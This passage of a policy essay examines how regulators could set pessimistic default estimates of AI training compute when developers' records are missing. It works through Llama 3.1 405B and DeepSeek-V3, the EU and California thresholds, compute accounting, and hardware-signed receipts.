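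These measurements allow a much closer estimate. At the 400 trillion operations a second per chip that Meta measured on 16,384 chips, 30.84 million GPU-hours come to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 17 percent above the reported figure and well within the 30 percent error margin in the EU guidelines. Breakdowns probably explain little of the gap, because Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures reduced this run's utilisation by only about 1 percent. The GPU-hours may include later training stages that Meta's figure leaves out.

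A regulator without the job logs would calculate an even higher ceiling. Meta had about 24,000 chips in its cluster but used at most about 16,000 of them for this model. If 16,384 chips had supplied all the GPU-hours, the run would have taken 78 days. A regulator that knew only the cluster's size and that duration would get 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times Meta's figure.

### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks down the chip time as follows:

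| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training, which turns the model into a usable assistant | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 |

The report does not state a total in FLOP, but the architecture-based formula gives an estimate. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

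6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If the H800 has the same peak rate as the H100, the ceiling for all 2.788 million GPU-hours is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. That is three times the estimate, about the same ratio as for Llama. But DeepSeek did most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed, so the ceiling for this run is about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

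| Basis of the figure | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours at the 16-bit peak rate | 1.1 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| GPU-hours at the 8-bit peak rate | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^25 |

All of these figures put Llama above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only the ceilings put it above California's threshold of 10^26. DeepSeek-V3 is well below 10^25 by the best estimate, just below it at the 16-bit peak rate, and well above it at the 8-bit peak rate.

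All of this assumes that DeepSeek reported its GPU-hours correctly. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* mentions that some people doubt the company's training figures. A ceiling protects a regulator when utilisation is unknown, but if a developer understates its chips or hours, the ceiling will be proportionally too low.

### The number format

A number format determines how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but lets the chip process more of them per second. The European Commission's guidelines count all operations equally, whatever the format. Erben and colleagues agree, because models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in ability when one uses less precise numbers.

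For a ceiling, this means that the format can matter as much as the number of chips. Training runs often mix formats. DeepSeek kept attention, the part of the model that relates words to each other, and several smaller components at 16 or 32 bits. If s is the share of chip time spent on 8-bit calculations, the average peak rate is:

peak rate = 989 trillion × (1 + s)

DeepSeek-V3's 16-bit ceiling is so close to 10^25 that a value of s above 0.8 percent would push it over. The company could not realistically get back under 10^25 by documenting which parts of the model used 16-bit numbers. Running the whole cluster for ten more hours would also have pushed the total over, even at the 16-bit rate.

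Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak rate of the smallest number format as a conservative baseline where different formats share the same chips, though they accept that this may overstate the total. The same rule would double Meta's ceiling to 2.2 × 10^26 unless the company showed that it had trained with 16-bit numbers. Meta would therefore have a good reason to keep a record of its training configuration, but a developer that trained mostly with 8-bit numbers would gain almost nothing from keeping one.

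A compute threshold could instead weight operations by their number of bits, as American export controls do in rating chips. DeepSeek-V3's ceiling would then stay at 9.9 × 10^24 in 16-bit terms, whichever number format the company used. But a model trained with 8-bit numbers would count for only half as much as an equally capable 16-bit model, so developers could train larger models without reaching the threshold.

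### Is the peak rate too pessimistic?

No large training run comes near its chips' peak rate. According to Erben and colleagues, language models typically reach 20 to 60 percent of it, so a compute ceiling based on the peak rate is usually 1.7 to 5 times the true figure. A model that used as little as 2 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore be counted as above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

A regulator could instead publish a default utilisation of 60 percent, which is closer to the 95 percent standard in the European emissions guidance than the peak rate is.

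| Utilisation assumed | Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 60 percent | 6.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Implied by active parameters and tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

With the lower default, Llama would fall back below 10^26, while DeepSeek-V3 would stay above 10^25. But 60 percent is only the top of a typical range, and engineers keep finding ways to use chips more efficiently. A developer that reached 70 percent could lower its reported compute by withholding its measurements. The regulator would have to revise the default as practice improved, and would need measurements from the most efficient developers to do so.

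### Combining two kinds of evidence

The parameter-based formula can also produce a ceiling, but for some models it is far too high. If a regulator knew that DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters but not how many were active, it would have to count them all. This would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, 18 times the estimate based on active parameters and three times the 8-bit ceiling. If their inputs are right, neither ceiling can be too low, so the regulator can safely use the lower one.

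Estimates need different treatment because they may be too low. Erben and colleagues suggest taking the harmonic mean of the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates, which leans towards the smaller number. For Llama, estimates of 4.4 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 would give 4.1 × 10^25. This method is reasonable for a developer with good data, but a pessimistic rule would take the higher estimate or add a margin.

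The study also gives some guidance on the size of the margin. Earlier research found that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most, even if some inputs are guesses. A developer that had lost its throughput data could therefore double the parameter-based estimate. For DeepSeek-V3 that gives 6.6 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold, while the 8-bit ceiling is above it. The American rule for scrubbers similarly allows a less pessimistic value when there is partial evidence.

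Even for an open-weight model, the token count comes from the developer. Halving the count would halve the compute estimate, so the regulator would need the data-loading logs or other evidence of how much text the model processed. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten between the two methods as evidence that a developer had broken the rules, so a figure two or three times too low could pass.

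Electricity records can help check the GPU-hours. Each H100 in Meta's cluster could draw up to 700 watts, so the chips would use at most 21.6 gigawatt-hours over 30.84 million GPU-hours. If the meter showed only 5 gigawatt-hours, either the hours were wrong or the chips had been idle for much of the time. But Heim and colleagues point out that power use does not rise in proportion to the work done, so a meter reading cannot be converted directly into FLOP.

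### An illustrative scale for gaps in the logs

The American scale for power plants can be adapted to training compute. The version below is hypothetical, and its percentages and time limits come from the power-plant rule, not from evidence about AI. It applies when the regulator knows which chips were used for the run and for how long, but some throughput data is missing. Availability is the share of the run's GPU-hours with accepted throughput data.

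| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 90th percentile of the run's own hourly utilisation |
| 90 to 95 percent | Up to 8 hours: average of the hour before and the hour after | 95th percentile |
| 80 to 90 percent | Highest hourly utilisation in the run | The same |
| Below 80 percent | Peak rate | The same |

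Suppose that a developer trains a model on 2,500 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second. Utilisation averages 40 percent, with a 90th percentile of 45, a 95th of 47 and a maximum of 50. With complete records, the run used 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If all the missing data fall in long gaps, the developer would report:

| Availability | Utilisation assumed for the gaps | Reported compute |
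|---|---|---|
| 96 percent | 45 percent | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| 92 percent | 47 percent | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| 85 percent | 50 percent | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| 75 percent | 100 percent | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| No data | 100 percent | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The middle levels hardly change the total, because a large training run computes at a fairly steady rate. Meta's measurements for three set-ups ranged only from 38 to 43 percent of the peak rate. In this respect compute resembles CO2 more than sulphur dioxide. So the peak rate is the only substitute on the scale that gives the developer much reason to worry.

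This also makes the last step very large. At 81 percent availability the developer in the example would report 9.1 × 10^24, and at 79 percent 1.1 × 10^25, so a small loss of data would make the model subject to the EU's extra duties. A regulator could avoid the jump by applying the peak rate only to missing hours beyond the first 20 percent. The total would then be 9.2 × 10^24 at 79 percent availability.

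Because training runs at a steady rate, cheating at the top of the scale is also limited. If the developer switched off its throughput logs for 5 percent of the run and the chips reached 60 percent instead of 40 during that time, it would hide only about 2.4 percent of the total. It could hide far more by leaving out whole groups of chips, which a scale for throughput would not reveal.

Power plants calculate availability over at least a year in most cases, but training runs usually last two to four months. If availability were reset for each run, a developer that lost a fifth of its data in one run would face no consequences in the next. The regulator could carry availability over between runs, although teams and equipment may change in the meantime.

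### Unknown chips and unknown dates

The scale cannot be used if nobody can show which chips did the work, or when. The EU's border levy deals with a similar gap by giving materials of unknown origin the highest default of any country. An equivalent rule for compute, again as an illustration, would replace each unknown input with the least favourable value that the remaining evidence allows:

- An unknown chip type counts as the fastest chip the developer had access to.
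- An unknown number format counts as the fastest format the chip supports.
- If the number of chips is unknown, the whole cluster counts.
- If the dates are unknown, the run extends from the end of the last documented job to the model's release.

A hypothetical company owns 2,000 older chips with a peak rate of 300 trillion operations a second and 1,000 H100s. Its log shows that 1,000 chips trained a model for 60 days but not which ones. The ceiling is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP if they were the older chips and 5.1 × 10^24 if they were the H100s. The EU guidelines use a weighted average of peak rates for runs on mixed hardware, and applying that to the company's whole stock would give 2.7 × 10^24. A company that had used the H100s could then cut its figure almost in half by losing the record of which chips it used. Under the highest-value rule, its figure would stay at 5.1 × 10^24, and a company that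 had used the older chips would have a reason to prove it.

Unknown dates are likely to raise the figure the most. Erben and colleagues report that researchers consider a training run of more than a year unlikely, so a regulator could use one year as an upper limit. The table applies this to DeepSeek's published figures, in a hypothetical case where the company could prove less and less.

| What the developer can prove | Ceiling | Multiple of the best estimate |
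|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours and 16-bit numbers | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3 |
| GPU-hours only | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 2,048 chips, but neither dates nor format | 1.3 × 10^26 | 39 |

In the last row, the calculated figure for a model that probably took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds both the EU's and California's thresholds. Because the unfavourable assumptions multiply, a developer with several small gaps can end up with a figure that nobody believes. In the EU, such a result might be hard to defend as proportionate. It would be easier to justify if the developer could lower it with partial evidence, such as a cloud bill showing the rental dates or a reliably dated file from the finished model.

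A developer might have records showing that 5,000 chips were busy all year but be unable to separate training from research and from answering customers' requests. Sharing chips makes this worse because, according to Erben and colleagues, tools cannot measure utilisation separately for several programs running on the same chip. Data on power use and network traffic can help, because large training runs keep chips busy at a steady rate and communicate in regular patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that identified the type of AI program correctly 95 percent of the time. The tests probably used more uniform programs than a real data centre runs, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake results in a report to a regulator.

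### What a ceiling leaves out

A ceiling covers only the chips and hours used to calculate it. It may leave out some compute that the law counts and include some that the law does not.

Failed runs and experiments can make the figure too high or too low. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million GPU-hours excludes earlier research and test runs. The EU guidelines also exclude such runs if their only contribution was what engineers learned from them. A regulator that counted the whole cluster's time would include them. The developer would then need records of its failed runs as well as its successful one, and few companies have much reason to document abandoned experiments in detail.

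Synthetic data may be generated on chips that aren't used for the training run. A developer can buy the data or generate them with another company's model, and its own chip logs then won't include that compute. Unlike the EU guidelines, Erben and colleagues would generally leave out the compute that generates private synthetic data, because other models can reuse the data. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to DeepSeek-V3 from its DeepSeek-R1 models, but its table of GPU-hours has no separate line for producing the training examples. If the EU rules applied, the 9.9 × 10^24 figure might therefore not be a true ceiling, even for a run that used only 16-bit numbers.

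Other companies can continue training an open-weight model after its release. Their chip time does not appear in the original developer's records, and the developer may not know who they are. The total compute used to train a later version can therefore exceed the ceiling for the original model.

A developer may also divide its training between several cloud providers. If it uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each of three providers, the total is 1.2 × 10^25, but no provider sees more than 4 × 10^24. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to report how fast a customer can compute as well as the total compute it uses. A customer that rents enough chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in three months but leaves after one month would stand out, although it might have finished a smaller job.

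Finally, a regulator cannot include chips that it does not know exist. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and fast internal connections. At the 16-bit rate, that is about 100,000 H100s. Meta's cluster of 24,000 chips was about a quarter of that size, and DeepSeek's would have been about a fiftieth. If a developer trained a model on an unreported cluster, there would be no documented hours to multiply, and a ceiling calculated correctly from its declared chips could still leave out the whole run.

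## Would such a figure make AI developers keep verifiable records?

A pessimistic compute figure would give developers a strong reason to keep records only if their true compute is below a legal threshold and their ceiling is above it. Other developers would have the same duties whatever their records showed. The incentive would reach more companies under an agreement that limited compute, because every unexplained hour could count against a company's allowance. No published proposal appears to apply a punitive default value to missing training-compute data, so the rules here are illustrations.

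### Which developers would gain

Because developers do not pay for each FLOP, records can change a developer's legal position only if:

true compute < threshold < ceiling

The table applies this condition to Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and two hypothetical runs. The ceilings are about six times the true figure, as happens when a developer can prove its GPU-hours but not its number format or utilisation.

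| Model | True compute (best estimate) | Ceiling | EU threshold, 10^25 | California and New York, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small run | 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | Below either way | Below either way |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | Below only with records | Below either way |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | Above either way | Below only with records |
| Very large run | 5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^27 | Above either way | Above either way |

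If the ceiling is six times the true figure, records can keep a model below the EU threshold when its training compute is between about 1.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If the developer cannot prove its dates either, the ceiling may be about 39 times the true figure, and the range starts at 2.6 × 10^23. A harsher default gives more developers a reason to keep records, but only by assigning implausible figures to small models.

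The developer of the very large run has the same duties with or without a log. The default would at least remove any advantage the developer might get from losing the log, and the regulator would classify the model correctly. EU law gives developers a small reason to prove a lower figure even above the threshold, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds 10^25 when a provider argues that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

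Even developers within the range would need records only good enough to bring the ceiling below the threshold. Meta would have to show that its chips averaged less than about 900 trillion operations a second over Llama's 30.84 million GPU-hours, and it measured about 400 trillion. DeepSeek would have to show an average below about 1,000 trillion, and the best estimate is about 330 trillion. A rough throughput log would be enough for either company. In an emissions market, by contrast, more precise records keep saving a company money until the margin is gone.

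A developer also has to decide how much to log before it knows where the total will end up. Its expected gain is roughly:

gain = chance that records change its position × (cost of duties avoided − cost of audit and disclosure) − cost of logging

Suppose that the duties cost €6 million, the audit and disclosure €1 million, and the logging €500,000. A developer with a 25 percent chance of ending up in the range gains €750,000 on average by keeping the log. At a 5 percent chance it loses €250,000 on average, and at 10 percent it breaks even. A company that trains many mid-sized models would therefore have more reason to log everything than one that trains a single very large model each year.

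### The case for a pessimistic default

The main argument for a default is that it puts the burden of proof on the company that has the data. Poor records currently protect a developer under California's law. With a default, the state would need to know only how many chips the developer had and for how long. The developer could then accept the resulting ceiling or produce evidence for a lower figure.

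Officials can also apply a default without proof or admission of wrongdoing, whereas the Commission has to establish a breach before it can fine a provider under the AI Act. The default applies whether someone deleted a log or the log never existed, so officials don't have to find out which.

Developers already collect much of the evidence, since their engineers monitor throughput to find faults. A default could affect whether a company keeps these data for years and in a form that an outsider can check. Keeping such records costs little while a model is training, but reconstructing the data later may be impossible.

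The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. A developer wrongly placed above the threshold can correct the mistake by producing its records, but if a model is wrongly left below it, the mistake may go unnoticed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that more capable models are likely to have dangerous capabilities that nobody has yet seen in existing ones.

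### Secrecy

A developer may value secrecy more than a lower figure. Anyone who knows how much compute a model took can compare it with the model's test results and work out how efficient the developer's methods are. If a very capable model took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its developer might rather accept €6 million of extra duties than let competitors find out.

Developers can avoid much of this cost, because a threshold requires only a yes-or-no answer. A developer could show an auditor that it stayed below 10^25 FLOP without publishing the total, just as Grossman's seller could label a box "at least six". The developer could also give the total to the regulator in confidence.

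Technical methods could reduce the exposure further. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system in which devices on a data centre's network cables capture data as evidence of what the chips are running. The developer stores the data, and the verifier receives only signed hashes, which are short codes calculated from it. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a hash, but changing the data would change the hash. The verifier can later pick some of the data at random, and the developer must then enter it into a secure environment that produces only a disclosure in an agreed format.

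In the United States, compulsory reporting could also face constitutional objections. The law-journal article *Compute Monitoring* concludes that mandatory disclosure of routine compute data is probably permissible under the First Amendment, but that subjective or burdensome reporting requirements might not be. A default based on chips and hours requires little beyond routine data, so it would be harder to challenge than a rule requiring developers to explain the purpose of every workload.

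Some developers would still choose the ceiling. If the law exists to get large models tested, this is acceptable, because those developers must then do the testing. If the regulator needs the records themselves, for example to compare compute across the industry, it would have to require them directly and fine companies that don't keep them.

### Small developers

A small developer has fewer staff to maintain logs, and an audit costs it more in proportion to its revenue. But a ceiling cannot put a model above a threshold if the developer had too few chips to reach it. Fewer than about 160 H100s could not reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, even at their 8-bit peak rate, so their owner would need to prove only how many chips it had.

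The burden is heavier for a developer with a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Suppose a start-up rents 512 H100s for 90 days. Its ceiling at the 8-bit rate is 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. If it cannot prove the dates and the regulator assumes a year, the ceiling rises to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. A dated rental invoice would prove the rental period, and the start-up probably already has one in its accounts.

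A university that owns 2,000 H100s and shares them among 20 research groups has no such invoice. If none of the groups kept job logs, the ceiling for the whole cluster over a year would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a strict rule would assign that figure to each group's model. A regulator could avoid this by accepting partial evidence, such as the cluster's booking calendar, or by applying a milder rule to a developer's first gap, as the American power-plant rules do for new monitors.

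A default may also penalise work that regulators want to encourage. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for compute accounting that is practical, is hard to game and does not discourage responsible risk management. Under a ceiling based on the whole cluster, a developer that ran extensive safety tests without labelling them would have a higher figure than one that ran none. To avoid this, the regulator could require only fairly light evidence to subtract safety tests, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety testing.

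### False records

A high default makes a false low figure more valuable to a developer. Suppose a model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Honest records and the default would both put it above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the developer would gain nothing by keeping them, but would gain from records altered to show 9 × 10^24.

The default does not create this temptation, since a developer can already understate a compute figure by making an optimistic estimate and describing its method. To do so under the default, it would have to forge job logs and throughput data, and make them agree with the cloud provider's bills and the electricity meter. Forged logs are also stronger evidence of intent in court than an optimistic estimate.

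Hashes of the training logs would make forgery harder if the developer had to send them while the model was training, because logs rewritten after the run would not match the hashes. But a log that was false from the start would also produce a valid hash, so someone would still have to compare the logs with what the chips did.

### Chips that nobody declared

A ceiling is too low if a developer leaves out some of its chips, so the regulator needs an independent count. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) identifies the same problem in plans to monitor AI companies. Auditors have to check that the compute they can see matches the company's claims, and that the company has no compute they cannot see. Lifland therefore thinks nearly all such plans need an inventory of chips.

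Chips are easier to count than most things in software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as technically viable for officials to measure and concentrated in a few companies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if they had access. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but they need better protection against tampering.

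A developer can also hide a run by dividing it. Seferis and Fist call splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation "compute structuring", and conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect it. Their method relies on providers, so it would not help where a developer runs its own data centre.

### Agreements that limit compute

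Records would be much more useful to a company with a fixed allowance of compute. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes limits of this kind. Its *How to pace the US frontier* recommends requirements on how American companies allocate their compute, followed by an international agreement if possible. It finds an alternative based on risk assessments less robust to government malice or incompetence, because judgements of risk are subjective.

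Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs and may spend at most 15 percent of its compute on research that makes its AI systems more capable. Over two weeks it has 33.6 million GPU-hours, so it can use 5 million for this research. Its logs do not account for 4 percent of its hours, or 1.3 million. If the regulator counts these hours toward the limit, the company loses more than a quarter of its allowance. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the lost research time is worth about $4 million every two weeks, or $105 million a year.

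Each missing hour now costs the company money, as each missing tonne does in an emissions market, so the company has an incentive to close gaps in its records. That incentive is larger for a company with 100,000 chips than for one with 1,000. It exists only while the limit is binding. A company that uses 5 percent of its compute for restricted research, for example, could leave 4 percent unexplained and still comply.

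### Compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure called compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours to have broken an agreement. The steps are:

1. The company registers its chips and declares what each of them did.
2. A verifier checks the declarations, for example by running some of the workloads again.
3. The verifier subtracts the verified hours from the total the chips could have worked.
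4. The remaining hours count as possible violations, and the company has to show that they are too few for a forbidden training run.

In a hypothetical case, an agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A data centre with 10,000 H100s accounts for 90 days as follows:

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 21.6 million |
| Verified service to customers | 12.0 million |
| Verified training of small models | 5.0 million |
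| Verified downtime and repairs | 2.0 million |
| Left over | 2.6 million |

At the 16-bit peak rate, 2.6 million hours allow at most 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the data centre passes. At the 8-bit rate, they allow 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and it fails. To pass at the 8-bit rate, it has to verify another 1.2 million hours, leaving no more than about 1.4 million unexplained. The last step is a pessimistic default because the verifier assumes that every unexplained hour went into one forbidden run at full speed.

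The verifier doesn't have to repeat all the work. If a share f of the declared hours is false and the verifier draws n jobs at random, in proportion to their hours, the chance of drawing at least one false job is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

A forbidden run at the 8-bit peak rate would take 1.4 million hours, or about 7 percent of the 19 million declared. A sample of 30 jobs would have a 90 percent chance of including part of it. At a realistic 40 percent of the 16-bit peak rate, the run would take about 7 million hours, and a sample of ten jobs would give a 99 percent chance. Small diversions are much harder to find. If 1 percent of the hours are false, a sample of 30 jobs has a 26 percent chance of including any of them, and the verifier would need about 300 jobs to reach 95 percent.

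The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises any false job it draws. To do this, the verifier has to run the developer's code and data on computers both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" between rival countries. A domestic regulator may find it easier to appoint an auditor that a company will accept. Scher and Thiergart think most of the mechanisms they survey need years of development.

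### Declared and actual operations

An honest declaration can still differ from what the chips did. Suppose a developer declares 10^25 FLOP, calculated from its model's design at six operations per parameter for each token, including two for the prediction. To save memory, the engineers had the chips discard each prediction's intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. If the chips repeated the whole prediction once, they performed eight operations instead of six, which raises the total to 1.33 × 10^25. If restarts after hardware failures repeated another sixth of the declared work, the total reaches 1.5 × 10^25.

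A verifier that compares the declaration with the chips' own counters would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP unexplained. These could come from recomputation or from a second model half the size of the declared one. If unexplained operations count against the developer, it has a good reason to save its training configuration and a record of each restart.

A developer could also blame recomputation for compute that a hidden run used. The verifier could test this by training the model for a few more steps with the declared configuration and timing them. If steps took much longer in the real run than in the test, the explanation is probably false.

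The law would also have to specify which operations to count. Under a limit of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, this model complies if officials count only the operations its design requires, but not if they count every operation the chips performed. Counting every operation is easier to check against hardware records, but it penalises a developer that repeats calculations because it has less memory, even though the repetition doesn't make the model more capable.

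### Logging every workload

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a fuller system of records in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every workload in GPU-hours, with the type of chip and the time window. For a research job, the log would also include the owner's name, the code and datasets, and links to any other jobs it started. For customer work, it would show the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results fed back into training. It would also include the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company keeps no data.

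The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent hours on an H100, and classify them with a mixture of AI and human review. It would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The proposal includes these two example disclosures, in percent of a company's compute:

| Use | Without a limit | With compute moved away from capabilities research |
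|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2 | 1 |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Capabilities research | 64 | 19 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, such as training stronger models and running experiments on better algorithms. The scheme puts all research in this category unless it has minimal effects on capabilities, so a project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. This is a pessimistic default for work that a company has logged but cannot show to be harmless.

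Compute that lacks a proper log entry is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen have the company estimate its idle compute, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks not yet in use. The published disclosure must also describe any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and give an estimated error rate. This makes unexplained hours public. A punitive default would go further and count them as capabilities research until the company explained them.

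A punitive default could make it harder for a company to hide research as idle time. If a company limited to using 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research reported another 3 percent as "idle" when it was really used for that research, it could do a fifth more research than the limit allows. Under a punitive default, it would need evidence that a chip was switched off or broken, such as repair tickets and power readings, before it could subtract the chip's hours.

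Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure to cheat. The figure is a projection for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) write that they published it quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

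If the 6 percent refers to all of a company's compute, a company that reports 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent. A cautious regulator could add the error to the reported figure, so a company would have to report no more than 9 percent to meet a 15 percent limit. If better logs halved the error, the company could report up to 12 percent. For the company with 100,000 chips, the extra 3 points amount to about a million GPU-hours every two weeks. As in the European method for emissions, the margin would shrink as the evidence improved.

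Auditors would still have difficulty with compute outside the company. A developer could run experiments on rented chips or use another company's model for research. Dean and Larsen want each company to state that it does neither, in a document that carries legal liability. They expect this to increase internal checking, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they were not signing a false statement.

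### The nearest existing proposals

Several proposals contain part of the idea. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) write that "false-positives are better than false-negatives", meaning they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They say the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but they allow exceptions so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and outside access to their models. Their rule covers work that is hard to classify, but it sets no figure for unrecorded work.

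*Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily*, an online post, proposes requiring AI companies to publish their compute spending every day, with severe financial and criminal penalties for executives who deliberately understate it. These penalties would apply to false numbers, and prosecutors would have to prove intent. A default value would cover a company that publishes no usable number and says it lost the records.

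Compute accounting comes closest to a punitive default because, unlike the EU's substitute figure for companies that modify another developer's model, it gives the company that has the data the incentive to keep records. However, Scher and Thiergart present compute accounting as a way to detect violations and do not discuss deliberately setting the figure high to encourage record-keeping.

### Signed receipts from chips

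*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second processor that can observe what goes in and out of the chip. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key. Anyone could check the signature, but nobody without the key could forge it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the key.

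The processors could combine their statements across a cluster. A developer could then prove that it had trained a model with less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact total. It could also prove that no model above a threshold had ever been trained on a particular set of chips. Such proofs would answer much of the secrecy objection and make forgery far harder. They would not cover chips outside the set, so the regulator would still need an inventory. The second part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives counting FLOP across several chips as an example use of the technology.

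The technology is not ready for general use. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. They reported in April 2025 that Nvidia's existing security features, which encrypt data on the chip and can verify some claims about it, did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

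Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) would avoid relying on the chips at all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes hashing all the data on every cable that connects a cluster to the outside world, much as in the working paper's system. This is meant to make it infeasible to secretly take the results of an undeclared workload out of the data centre. The method does not count operations directly, but it could help verify which workloads ran. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that evidence about individual workloads is necessary because a model's total FLOP reveals too little to expose covert development.

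A regulator could accept receipts from some chips before every chip can produce them. If DeepSeek had receipts for half of the GPU-hours it used to train DeepSeek-V3, those hours would count at their actual compute, about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rest would count at the 8-bit peak rate, about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would still exceed the EU threshold. With receipts for about 60 percent of the hours, the model would fall below the threshold, and further receipts would not change its legal status.
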